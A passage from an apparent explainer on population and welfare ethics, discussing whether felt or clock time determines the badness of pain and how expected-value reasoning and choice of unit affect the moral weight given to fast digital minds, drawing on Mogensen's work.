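This may be a better argument for felt time than Simone's inability to tell her lives apart, because it doesn't depend on how anyone matches their moments. It still relies on an intuition, which could have other explanations. Eighty lives contain 80 times as many friendships and achievements, which may matter however long they last. In an earlier paper, Mogensen also gives some credence to the idea that neither felt nor clock duration matters fundamentally, and that something else makes longer pains worse. If so, the 80 lives could be better than one even though felt duration has no value of its own.

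### Small probabilities and large multipliers

Doubts about felt time have a different effect when the possible multiplier is very large. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance that felt time is the right measure for a kilo-em and a 90 percent chance that clock time is. If we fix the value of a human minute of pain at 1, the expected value of the kilo-em's minute at the same intensity is

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 101.

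For a digital mind running at a million times human speed, the same 10 percent credence in the felt-time view gives an expected multiplier of about 100,000, so someone who thought the view was probably false would still give such minds enormous weight.

But the choice of unit, which changed the flycatcher's multiplier from 1.6 to 1.3, matters far more here. If we fix the value of the kilo-em's minute at 1 instead, the human minute has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.9. The kilo-em's pain then counts only 1.1 times as much as the human's, rather than 101 times, even though our beliefs haven't changed.

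Mogensen concludes that fast digital minds deserve significantly less weight than the felt-time view would give them, and that their share of all future welfare may be much smaller than others have estimated. He also notes that if faster experience makes a pain worse only by closing gaps in consciousness, it could make the pain a million times worse only if people are conscious for no more than about a millionth of their waking lives.
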